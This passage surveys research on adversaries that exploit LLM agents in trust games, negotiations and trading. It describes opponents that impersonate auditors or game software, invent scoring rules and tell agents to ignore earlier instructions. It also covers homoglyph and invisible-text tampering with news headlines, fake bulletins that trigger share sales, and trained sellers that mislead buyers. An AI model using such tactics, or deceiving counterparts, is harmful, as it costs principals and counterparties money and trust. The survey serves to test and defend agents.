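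Suppose the investor sends 10 units, so the trustee receives 30. If the trustee returns half, the investor finishes the round with 10 + 15 = 25 units and the trustee with 15. If it returns a quarter, the investor has 17.5 and the trustee 22.5. More generally, an investor who sends *x* units and gets back a share *s* of the tripled sum ends up with

20 − *x* + 3*sx*,

which is more than 20 only if *s* is above one third. Keeping everything earns 200 units over ten rounds, and this is the investor's outside option.

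The researchers first recorded how each model invested when the trustee's repayments were random. This trustee returns half on average, so sending all 20 units every round would earn about 300. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely sent more than 10, even after the trustee had returned nearly everything. Their caution protected them from bad trustees but reduced their earnings here. Gemini 1.5 responded most strongly to repayments, and GPT-3.5 responded moderately, much as people did.

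Zhang and colleagues then trained two trustees for each model, again by having them practise on a predictor. They trained one to maximise its own earnings over the ten rounds and the other to make its total equal to the investor's.

### The trustee that wants the most

People soon stop investing in a trustee that never repays them. The profit-seeking trustee that Dezfouli and colleagues trained therefore began its games against people with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to invest more.

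The profit-seeking trustee earned 273 units against people and 377 against GPT-3.5, which kept investing heavily despite low repayments. It earned 205 against Gemini 1.5, which earned 224. Zhang and colleagues say the trustee also earned less than the investor against GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Those two models invested so little that the trustee had to keep offering high repayments so that they would continue investing.

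Gemini finished 24 units above its outside option, even though the trustee had been trained only to increase its own earnings. Each invested unit becomes three, so the two players' combined earnings equal 200 plus twice the amount invested. They earned 429 units together, so Gemini invested about 115 of its 200 units.

GPT-3.5 could have earned at most 223 units, and only by investing everything. To get back more than the 200 it started with, it had to invest over 94% of its units. It probably ended with less than 200, which in this case is a real loss because it could have kept them all.

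These comparisons are weaker evidence about which model is safest than they seem. Each model faced its own adversary, which was trained against a predictor of that model's behaviour. The predictor was based only on how the model played with a random trustee. Such a trustee seldom repays generously several times in a row, so the predictor had few examples of how the model reacts to someone patiently building trust. DeepSeek-V3 may have been hard to exploit, or its adversary may have been trained against an inaccurate predictor.

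### The trustee that wants equality

People invested a lot with the equality-seeking trustee, even though its repayment rate fell from the third round onwards, and both sides earned high totals. GPT-3.5 kept investing when it got little or nothing back in the early rounds, so its trustee had to repay more later to even out their totals. Gemini 1.5 invested more after high early repayments and settled at a moderate level. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 steadily reduced their investments, and they and their trustees earned low totals.

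Zhang and colleagues take this as a failure by the two cautious models to recognise a cooperative partner. But equal earnings are not always good for an investor:

| Units invested | Share the trustee returns to equalise the round | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | One third | 20 |
| 15 | Four ninths | 25 |
| 20 | One half | 30 |

If the investor sends 5 units, equality requires the trustee to keep everything, so the investor loses those 5 units. Over the whole game, equal totals leave the investor with more than 200 units only if it invests more than 100, or more than 10 a round on average. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 had rarely invested more than 10 units in a round with the random trustee. If they were equally careful here and the trustee achieved its aim, they earned less than they would have by investing nothing, so cutting their investments was a reasonable response.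 They might have done better by investing much more, but they could not have known what the trustee wanted.

### Why the same habit hurts in one game and helps in the other

In both games, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 responded weakly to what had just happened. This made them predictable in the planet game, so the adversary could hide the non-target planet's rewards with little risk. The agents could not refuse to choose, and every choice of the target counted as a success for the adversary.

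In the trust game, the same models could keep their money instead of investing it. Even an adversary that can predict exactly what a cautious investor will do can't earn much if the investor invests very little.

GPT-3.5 had the opposite record. It was the hardest to steer in the first game because it tended to try the other planet after disappointments, but in the second game it kept investing with a trustee that paid it badly. A single score for resistance to manipulated rewards would therefore mislead a buyer. Resistance also depends on whether the agent can refuse to take part and whether it starts out cautious.

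Caution does not help much with ordinary errands. An agent that has to buy coffee every week must choose one seller or the other, so its situation is closer to the space explorer's than to the investor's.

### When the agent's training includes the adversary

In the planet and trust games, the adversary changes only what the agent has read. An adversary can steer an agent more lastingly if the agent's developer keeps training it on its own interactions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this in repeated games between two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

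Both copies learnt from the points they earned in a series of five episodes of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every episode. The other copy, the shaper, received a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after all five episodes, so its training rewarded earlier moves that made the learner easier to exploit later.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners both ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10. During training, the shaper cooperated a lot at first, cut back to a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and then slowly cooperated even less, much as the profit-seeking trustee lowered its repayments. An ordinary learner given a summary of the current episode did not achieve this. That suggests extra information alone was not enough, although the shaper's count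 covered all the episodes so far, not just the current one.

Here the steering harms the victim. It could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so almost all of its choices were dominated. The same method can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, where two players do best by coordinating on the riskier option, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each, while a shaper raised both players' averages to 3.96.

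The result may not carry over to current commercial agents. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model that answered with a single token, and the victim trained only on games against the shaper. A shopping agent's weights don't normally change after each purchase. If its maker later trains it on millions of purchases, a single shop will account for only a tiny share, though a large marketplace might account for much more.

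An agent with fixed weights can still carry trust forward in a written record. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate repeatedly in a group in which one party secretly prefers that no deal be reached, and they update their trust in each partner after every game. In one version, the agent reports whether a partner behaved well and a formula turns the reports into a score. The standard formula of this kind, with *g* good reports and *b* bad ones, is

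trust = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

A new partner starts with a score of 1/2. Six good deals raise it to 7/8, or about 0.88, and one betrayal then lowers it only to 0.78.

A seller can exploit such a record by choosing when to cheat. When Lei and colleagues asked their simulated sellers about the first rounds of a market, before buyers had many ratings, about 43% of the answers showed an intention to take advantage. A more patient seller could build up a score first. After six honest deals, it could cheat six times before its score fell to a stranger's, and it could save the cheating for the largest orders.

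## Can a counterpart talk a negotiating agent into a losing deal?

A counterpart that can talk to an agent can influence it through more than the timing of rewards. It can name a price, plead, threaten or lie, and change its approach after each reply. But no deal takes effect unless the agent agrees.

Suppose an agent is selling a camera for an owner who could get $400 elsewhere, and the buyer would pay up to $500. Any price between these limits, called reservation prices, leaves both sides better off, so they are bargaining over how to share $100 of surplus. If the agent sells at $410, it has bargained badly but its owner still gains $10, whereas selling at $390 is a losing deal because the owner could have got $10 more elsewhere. Most research on bargaining tactics measures bad prices. Losing deals are rarer, except when the agent runs on a weak model or researchers have optimised its opponent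 for profit.

### How far does the first number pull the price?

Anchoring is the pull of an early number on later judgements and on the final price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tested it with three old Gemini models, which had to buy a camera in a simulated market called AgoraBench. These are the average prices they paid:

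| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Raising the seller's opening price by $30 raised the final price by $5 to $15. Making the first offer helped the two Pro models, but Flash paid about $10 more when it made the first offer than when the seller opened at $520. The averages are reported without a measure of spread, so the smaller differences could be noise.

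A high asking price can also be evidence, since a buyer who knows little about cameras may reasonably take it as a sign of quality. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied a case where that explanation doesn't apply. Their agents bargained over the price of a car and nine other terms, and each agent's score depended only on those terms. Each agent also had a private weight on price. In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price was only weakly related to either side's weight but strongly related to the first price proposed. If the opening price had mattered because it revealed how much the opener cared about price, the final price should have tracked the weights too.

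Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models. The buyer knows whether demand for its product is high or low, and the two sides must agree on a quantity and a total payment. When the buyer opened, the correlation between the first offer and the final contract was 0.91 for quantity and 0.86 for payment. Much of this correlation may not come from anchoring on the first offer. The efficient order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low, and buyers opened at about 78 and 42, so first and final quantities would have moved together anyway.

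Speaking first made little difference. Buyers kept 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. The size of the opening demand may matter more. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82 to 92% of the surplus in its first offers. Against the flagship models of OpenAI and Alibaba, it kept 67% as buyer and 48% as seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as seller. Three models are too few to show that the opening demands caused these results.

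People may be better than LLM agents at agreeing on a price midway between the two sides' limits. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a house sale in which the seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The median human deal was $230,000. When GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4o Mini bargained with copies of themselves, the median was $225,000, which left the seller with no surplus. Some models often revealed their limit early when selling, although they were told not to. The models also responded inconsistently when the researchers gave one side more time or a better alternative, so a stronger position did not reliably get them a better price.

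### Knowing what the other side wants

A skilled negotiator looks for terms that matter more to the other side than to their own. If a car buyer badly wants an extended warranty and the seller hardly cares, the seller should offer one in return for a higher price.

To test this, Cosentino and colleagues gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, in which neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both sides received such a list. The main model, Qwen3-235B, writes out its reasoning, so the researchers could check that reasoning for assumptions about its counterpart.

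The agents understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers had said about the seller's main priorities was right. But the seller got no visible benefit from knowing what the buyer wanted. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal. Given the standard errors, the buyer's gain is unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss could be.

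The agents went wrong by making concessions without trading them for better terms. When an agent's offer moved towards something it thought its counterpart wanted, the same offer usually didn't improve the terms that mattered most to the agent itself. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior ended up with almost the same price, within $1,000 on average, as sellers that got their preference.

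The problem persisted when both agents had to write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Informed agents failed to reach a deal in 20% of negotiations, up from 13%, and the deals they did reach were no more efficient. Each proposed trade could make sense by itself but not fit with the one before it.

A buyer facing a seller like this might gain just by announcing its priorities. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the lists were accurate and came from the researchers. An agent might be more suspicious of a list from the buyer.

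### Does lying pay, and does believing cost?

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied what happens in a negotiation when one agent knows more than the other. A buyer and a seller of groceries negotiated for up to six rounds. In each round, they sent each other a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one agent knew the other's limit, while the other knew only the range from which the researchers had drawn the first agent's limit.

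GPT-5.2 then read the conversations and scored the agents from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading statements that were technically true, and 2 meant keeping quiet. Informed agents running on five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, slightly more trusting than the midpoint.

Yet the trusting side, which had less information, got the better price. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, buyers kept 52% of the surplus when both sides had full information and 70% when only the seller did. Sellers did about as well when only the buyer had full information. Standard bargaining theory predicts the opposite, because an agent that knows the other side's limit should be able to push the price close to it.

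Anchoring seems to explain much of the reversal. Suppose the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice is $1.80 and the buyer knows only that it lies between $1.20 and $2.10. The typical uninformed agent opened about a fifth of the way into the range, which here would be $1.38, too low for the seller to accept. A buyer that knew the limit would seldom start below $1.80. The uninformed buyer can therefore concede a lot and still finish ahead. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7% when both sides had full information. Informed agents made slightly less aggressive opening offers and conceded more, so their misleading messages helped them little.

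These results come from models bargaining with copies of themselves, and a narrower range might have produced less extreme opening offers. The prices are stronger evidence than the honesty scores. When one researcher scored 20 conversations by hand, GPT-5.2's scores matched the researcher's exactly only 27% of the time. A second judge, GLM 5.2, also found the informed agents misleading, but the two judges agreed less about credulity.

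Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as it could against an untrained copy of itself. With one of two training methods, the average price in its deals as a seller rose slightly above the buyer's limit, even though each buyer knew its own limit. Buyers had kept 63% of the surplus against the untrained seller, but against the trained one they lost, on average, an amount equal to about 3% of it. The seller's honesty score also fell by 0.7 points, although its reward included no term for lying.

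When the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices, this seller still got extreme prices in the deals it closed, but it closed a deal in only 30% of negotiations, down from 76%. The messages evidently helped it reach deals more than they helped it raise the price.

### Can a show of emotion get a better price?

In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave buyers an emotion to express in each message, such as anger, sadness or happiness. Each buyer followed a policy, which was a table of the probabilities that one emotion would follow another. The researchers started with 20 policies, tested each in bargaining, and scored it on how much the buyer saved and how quickly. They kept the best policies and combined and altered others to make the next generation, repeating this for five generations. The sellers got no instructions about emotion.

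GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 each played buyer and seller, making nine pairings. In all nine, the evolved policies saved the buyer more than showing a fixed emotion or having no emotional instructions, and nearly every negotiation ended in a deal. As sellers, GPT-5 Mini conceded more to fixed displays of anger and disgust, and DeepSeek to sadness and fear, while Gemini hardly reacted. In one published conversation, a tearful buyer says it would have to skip meals to pay $85 for a chandelier. It gets the price down from $120 to $100, $8 below its target.

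The prompts encouraged both sides to be flexible and not to fuss over small differences, which probably made concessions easier to win. Long and colleagues also tested the policies on the same opponents they had used to evolve them. The experiment shows that a buyer can get a lower price by claiming hardship or anger, but it could not show a buyer talking a seller into a loss, because a deal counted as valid only if the price covered the seller's cost.

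### An opponent that keeps whatever pays

EvoEmo's search mainly varied emotions. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues used a search that varies the opponent's whole approach to the conversation. The opponent is always GPT-5.2, with a prompt that explains the game and tells it to maximise its own payoff. In each round, the search writes three variations of every prompt it has kept, plays each variation against the agent several times, and keeps the four that earn the opponent the highest average profit. Over five rounds, it tries at most 60 variations. Because the search uses only profit as feedback, it needs no judge to read the messages and no list of attacks to try.

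The two players take turns sending messages and making moves, with at most ten turns between them, in one of four games:

| Game | What the players decide | Surplus to share |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | How to split 100 units, when a deal costs each player 30 | 40 |
| Trade | What the opponent pays for a day's use of the agent's graphics processor, worth 80 to the opponent and costing the agent 40 | 40 |
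| Joint project | Who pays how much towards a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player | 40 |
| Auction | What to bid for an item worth 30 to each player, when the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid | Up to 30 |

In the first three games, an agent can always avoid a loss by refusing the deal or by contributing no more than 70 to the project. So if the opponent gets more than 40, the agent has made a losing choice. In the bargaining game, the 95-to-5 split discussed earlier gives the opponent 65 and leaves the agent at −25. The auction has no such cutoff, so the warning sign there is an opponent surplus above 25.

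### How the six models fared

These are the average surpluses in the bargaining game:

| Agent's model | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Agent after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

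All six agents lost money on average, although each had instructions to maximise its own payoff and could have refused.

The last two columns also show how often the agents accepted. An accepted offer leaves the players with 40 between them, and a failed negotiation leaves them with 0. For the first five models, the two averages add up to 40, so these agents accepted an offer in every game. For GPT-5.2, they add up to 39.1 − 13.1 = 26, so it accepted an offer in 26/40, or 65%, of games.

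This implies that GPT-5.2 accepted in about 65% of its games, or 13 out of 20. In those games, the opponent's average surplus would be 39.1/0.65, or about 60, and the agent's would be about −20. Wang and colleagues do not report these figures, and inferring them assumes that both averages come from the same games.

GPT-5.2's average loss was more than five times that of Kimi-K2, although GPT-5.2 looks like the most resistant model when measured by the opponent's profit. Kimi-K2 always accepted a deal, but on terms close to breaking even. A buyer choosing between the two would want to compare the agents' own losses, because the opponent's profit doesn't show how bad GPT-5.2's deals were when it failed to refuse.

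Weak models can make losing deals even without a trained opponent. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract with a negative profit. When the weakest model from each of three companies bargained with a copy of itself, 19.2% of negotiations still produced a contract that lost money for one side. The rate was 36% for GPT-4o Mini and 20% for Qwen2.5-14B, which don't reason before answering, and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can. Most of the errors came from buyers that paid more than they could expect to earn back. Calculating expected earnings is harder than checking whether a price covers a known cost.

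None of the flagship models in that test, which included GPT-5.2, accepted a losing contract from a copy of itself. The comparison with the bargaining game is rough because the tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a model's results against ordinary counterparts are a poor predictor of its results against one that has searched for its weaknesses.

The search also raised the opponent's average surplus for every model in the other three games:

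| Agent's model | Trade | Joint project | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1 to 60.3 | 14.5 to 70.0 | 12.2 to 29.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.7 to 48.8 | 21.0 to 45.5 | 14.5 to 20.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.6 to 48.5 | 17.3 to 39.0 | 6.8 to 24.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 24.8 to 45.3 | 16.0 to 37.8 | 9.2 to 27.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 19.7 to 40.5 | 19.8 to 30.0 | 4.5 to 27.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.9 to 36.8 | 16.5 to 31.3 | 7.6 to 16.8 |

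In the trade game, five of the six averages exceed 40, so those agents were renting out their processor at a loss, although Kimi-K2's loss may have been tiny. GPT-OSS-120B charged less than 20 on average for a rental that cost it 40. It also paid for the entire joint project every time, spending 100 on something worth 70 to it. The other agents' averages below 40 don't rule out losing deals, since better deals could have offset a few losses.

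The search was short, and the ranking of the models may partly reflect which tactics it happened to find against each. All six models are also old by now.

### Bargaining or disguised instructions?

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponents' messages by similar wording and had a language model label the groups, to see what the opponents had learned to say. Some groups contain ordinary haggling, in which the opponent opens with a very low offer, mentions a cheaper supplier, asks for the agent's lowest price, or proposes an even split. The opponent often adds false urgency, for example by saying that an offer is about to expire.

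In about half of the 21 groups, though, the opponent pretends to be someone else, such as an organiser, an auditor or the game's software. It makes false claims about how the game turns a share into a score, which bids are valid, or whether a technical fault will wipe out a late commitment. It may also invent a penalty for continuing to bargain, or tell the agent that this is a test and that accepting quickly earns a better mark.

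The paper says that the opponent does not rely mainly on prompt injection and that many of its messages would look harmless in a conventional security test. The paper's examples cast doubt on this, since several of the groups have "prompt injection" in their names and messages in others tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The researchers did not measure how much each tactic earned, so the share of the damage due to prompt injection is unknown.

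An agent can doubt a buyer's claim to have a cheaper supplier, but if it believes a false scoring rule, it will accept 5 units out of 100 while trying to maximise its score. A command can work without changing the agent's beliefs about the payoffs if the agent mistakes the opponent for someone it has to obey.

Wang and colleagues' outcome-based definition does not separate these tactics. Anyone trying to repair the agent has to separate them, because an agent that accepts rules only from whoever runs the game would be safe from false scoring rules and impersonated auditors, but not from a stubborn opponent who opens with an extreme offer.

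Researchers could separate gullibility from poor bargaining by repeating the search with an opponent that may name prices and talk about itself, but may not mention the rules or give orders. If the agents still made losing deals, they would be poor bargainers as well as gullible. The trained sellers in *Used Car Salesbots?* suggest that some losses would remain. In one published example, the trained model's messages are bland pleasantries, but its prices go past the other side's limit. However, both models were small, and the losses were far smaller than in the bargaining game.

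### What do simple games show about real contracts?

In these games, the agent knows its own costs, the arithmetic is easy, and it can refuse a deal without penalty, so its failures are hard to excuse. This also suggests that agents could do worse when a deal's value is harder to work out. A purchasing agent may not know exactly what a part is worth to its firm or what another supplier would charge, so it may not recognise a losing deal even when nobody is lying to it.

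In other ways the games are harsher than a real contract. The agent in a game can consult only its prompt, while a firm's agent could look up a price index, check the marketplace's actual rules or refer an odd claim to a person. The firm could also take a dishonest supplier to court or refuse to deal with it again, whereas the opponent in the game has no reputation to lose. The agents seem able to use outside help, since short written rules distilled from the games they had lost brought their average results back above zero against the same opponents.

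Claims about tests and scoring may also be less persuasive outside a laboratory. An agent in a bare game with 100 units to split has good reason to suspect that it is being tested, and so to believe a message about how the test works. A supplier would have to impersonate something more plausible in its own setting, as the opponent in the trade game did when it posed as a marketplace's compliance department and cited an invented benchmark for prices.

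There is little evidence from trades of real goods. Liang and Xu describe Project Deal, an experiment in which Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their personal belongings. Agents running on stronger models sold for more and bought for less than those running on weaker ones. This is a difference in skill and doesn't show that anyone deceived an agent into a loss.

A real adversary would also need to practice against the agent it wants to exploit, as the search did, and some will get the chance. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A single supplier may meet the agent only a few times a year, but a firm that sold negotiating software to many of those suppliers could compare their results and keep the tactics that earned the most.

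## Can false news and signals steer an investment agent?

A negotiating agent reads messages from a known counterparty who wants a better deal. An investment agent, by contrast, takes much of its evidence from news sites and social media, where the author may be a stranger who has already bet that a share will fall. The stranger can manipulate the agent by falsifying evidence about the returns from buying, selling or holding, without needing to access the agent or the exchange or change actual prices.

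Suppose an agent holds 100 shares worth $50 each and sells them all because of a false report of a fraud investigation. If the price is $52 a week later, its principal has missed a $200 gain, but if it is $48, she has avoided a $200 loss. Selling is therefore not a dominated choice, and showing that false news changed the agent's decision is not enough to show that its principal lost money. In the ten-round investment game, by contrast, the adversary decided how much to repay, which directly affected the agent's earnings.

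### From headlines to orders

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested the simplest design, in which one language model does everything. The prompt gives the model a stock's recent prices, indicators calculated from them, its current position and news. The model replies with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss.

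Other systems use the language model only to read the news. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built one in which a separate program forecasts the next day's price. The language model works out which company a headline is about and scores its tone from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The system averages each stock's scores over seven days and calculates

score = *wₚ* × forecast price change + *wₙ* × average tone,

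where the weights *wₚ* and *wₙ* add up to 1. It buys if the score is above a threshold, bets on a fall if the score is below minus that threshold, and otherwise holds cash.

Suppose the system gives the forecast a weight of 0.95 and the seven-day average tone a weight of 0.05, and buys when the score is above 0.02. If the forecast is a 1% rise and the average tone is 0.35, the score is 0.0095 + 0.0175 = 0.027, so the system buys. In one of the researchers' tests, text that human readers couldn't see moved the average tone of a day's nine NVIDIA headlines from about 0.50 to −0.89. A change of that size would lower the seven-day average by 0.2 and the score to 0.017, so the system would no longer buy. The altered headlines would also stay in the average for a week.

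In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a team of agents that divides the work much as an investment firm does. Analysts read prices, news, social media and company accounts. Two researchers then debate the analysts' reports, one arguing for buying and the other against. A trader proposes an order, and a risk manager makes the final decision. The later roles work from the analysts' conclusions, so a rumour can look like a finding by the time it reaches the trader.

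### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani and colleagues simulated trading in ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. With unaltered headlines, their system returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% when it used only price forecasts. They then reran the whole simulation for each stock and each day with news, altering only that stock's headlines on that day.

FinBERT, a language model that specialises in financial text, was tested with two changes to headlines that people wouldn't notice. One swapped letters in the company's name for look-alikes from another alphabet, which stopped the model from connecting the headline with the stock. The other added bad news in invisible text.

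| Change | Effect on headlines | Average change in return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 99.1% not matched to the stock | −3.67 points | −17.7 points |
| Invisible bad news | 65.6% switched between good and bad tone | −3.18 points | −17.7 points |

The worst case for both was Tesla on 28 February 2024. Using look-alike letters in NVIDIA's headlines the next day raised the return by 4.6 points. (The paper's abstract describes these as changes in annual returns, but they cover the full 14 months.)

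The average losses are surprisingly large, and they are evidence of a fragile trading system as much as of a powerful attack. News added about 11.3 points to the return across ten stocks over 14 months, and losing one stock's headlines for one day took away almost a third of that. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one wrong order affects many later trades because it reallocates money. But look-alike letters only make headlines go missing, so an ordinary one-day fault in the news feed should do similar damage.

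The researchers also replaced FinBERT with nine other models. OpenAI's o3 did best, with look-alike letters affecting 8.3% of days and moving the return by an average of 0.5 points in either direction. For GPT-5, the figures were 44.5% and 2.0 points. For all nine models, the share of days affected equals the drop in the share of headlines matched to the right stock, to the first decimal place. This is odd because a day can have several headlines, so the ranking of models calls for some caution.

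### Ordinary lies

False news can steer an investment agent without tampering with letters. Wang and Saxena gave an agent running on GPT-4o Mini a few sentences of fabricated information about each of 15 US stocks. The fabrications changed 62% of its decisions, while planted instructions changed only 14%. Invented events were the most effective type of fabrication, changing 79% of decisions, and vague claims about market mood were the least effective, changing 51%. Repeating 150 decisions with no attack changed none of them, so random variation can't explain the result.

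Two short bulletins about disgraced executives changed the decision on every stock in every run. The agent relied heavily on how such reports were presented. A report that always changed the decision could stop doing so entirely when it lost a cue such as a named source or a breaking-news tag, even though its claim stayed the same.

Reacting to the bulletins would often have been sensible if they had been true, and the agent had no tools to look for a second source. The experiment shows that the agent accepted its news feed as true, but it is weaker evidence about how an agent that can check the news would behave.

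Fake panels of market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold and only 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena argue that the real indicators in the prompt already justified buying, so the fake ones couldn't overturn the decision. A simpler explanation may be that the fake panels, which they describe as written to look favourable, gave an agent already planning to buy no reason to change its mind.

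In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three newer models, each managing 300 shares. After an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. GPT-5.6 Luna, which never traded without the report, sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

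Luna was more careful with some real hoaxes. It kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about a false tweet and a false report of explosions in Washington, and in nearly all of those replies it noted that the story needed confirmation. Yet it sold every time it saw a version of the fake press release that briefly cost the firm Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000. Its caution evidently depended on the kind of story or source.

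Smaller edits can also change decisions. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) altered details of real news, such as figures and causes, and favoured the kinds of edit that had already changed a Bitcoin trading agent's decisions. The attack changed 26.7% of the agent's decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but Liu and colleagues define this figure as the share of the agent's retrieved news that was fake, which is a very high proportion. Their method also wrote biases such as overconfidence into the agent's instructions, so false news alone may not account for the 26.7%.

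### Does a fixed procedure protect the agent?

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent that chooses its own steps and tools with one that follows fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks over one October. The test used real prices and fake news about crises and breakthroughs.

| Agent | News | Return | Largest share of money in one stock |
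|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own steps | None added | 7.81% | 39% |
| Chooses its own steps | Genuine | 11.59% | 80% |
| Chooses its own steps | Fake | 5.26% | 77% |
| Fixed stages | Fake | 5.83% | 19% |

The agent that chose its own steps ended up about $317 worse off with fake news than with genuine news. With either kind of news, it put over three-quarters of its money into one stock at some point, so a single lucky or unlucky bet could explain much of the difference.

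Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed stages partly shielded the other agent, whose return they describe as close to the clean baseline. But their comparison has no matching run of that agent without fake news. In their other experiments for the same month, it returned only 0.9 to 1.0% without fake news, about a sixth of what it earned with fake news. Either the runs differed in some other way or the fake news happened to be profitable.

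The agent with fixed stages made smaller bets. It had 27% of its money invested on average, compared with 69% for the other agent under fake news. Small, spread-out bets limit the agent's losses even if it believes the false news, and Yan and colleagues attribute the stability to such constraints rather than to resistance to misinformation.

### How a false signal passes through a team

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traced how false posts affected a chain of trading agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o Mini and traded Apple shares during November 2021. Three analyst agents, one each for social media, news and company accounts, reported to a coordinator, whose view became a trade after a risk check. The researchers wrote false negative posts about Apple and varied the share of them in what the social-media analyst read.

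As the share of false posts rose from 15% to 75%, the analyst's forecasts became steadily more pessimistic. The coordinator's forecasts moved about half as far. If the coordinator had weighted the three analysts equally and the other two had kept their views, its forecasts would have moved only a third as far as the analyst's, so it seems to have given extra weight to that analyst's forecasts.

Sua and colleagues then compared several ways of organising the work. These are the changes in the month's return, in percentage points, when 15%, 45% or 75% of the posts were false:

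| Design | 15% | 45% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts and one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Two coordinators that exchange views | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| One coordinator looks for good signs, another for bad | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators, each comparing two sources | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

Dividing the work and having several coordinators both helped. The designs with several coordinators also lost the least when the researchers switched to Qwen2.5-7B. But with that model, the ordinary team lost at least as much as the single agent once 45% of the posts were false.

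Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because the team's return rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points even when the invented posts were cheerful or gloomy at random and contained no useful information.

Na and colleagues tested a full team, with a debate and a risk manager, on Bitcoin and four large technology-related stocks from January to March 2026. They replaced 10% of the news articles with false ones. On days when the team would otherwise have decided differently, it made the decision the adversary wanted 22% of the time when the false articles favoured selling and 19% when they favoured buying. Neither the debate nor the risk manager reliably stopped the false news. Raising the share of false articles to 80% increased the success rate for buying to only 31%.

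The weakest role is harder to identify. Attacks on the risk manager succeeded 95 to 99% of the time, but they overrode its safety rules directly. An adversary who only publishes false stories can't do that and has to start with the analysts. Attacks on the social-media analyst succeeded slightly more often than those on the news analyst, but the posts contained planted instructions, and the difference could be chance.

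A simpler experiment by Na and colleagues shows how a vote can fail. Three analysts covered the market, news and social media, and only the news was false. The table gives the attack's success rate with GPT-4.1:

| How the reports become a decision | False news favours selling | False news favours buying |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise after reading each other's reports | 1.7% | 14.2% |
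| Analysts work in sequence | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent weighs all the reports | 5.6% | 23.6% |

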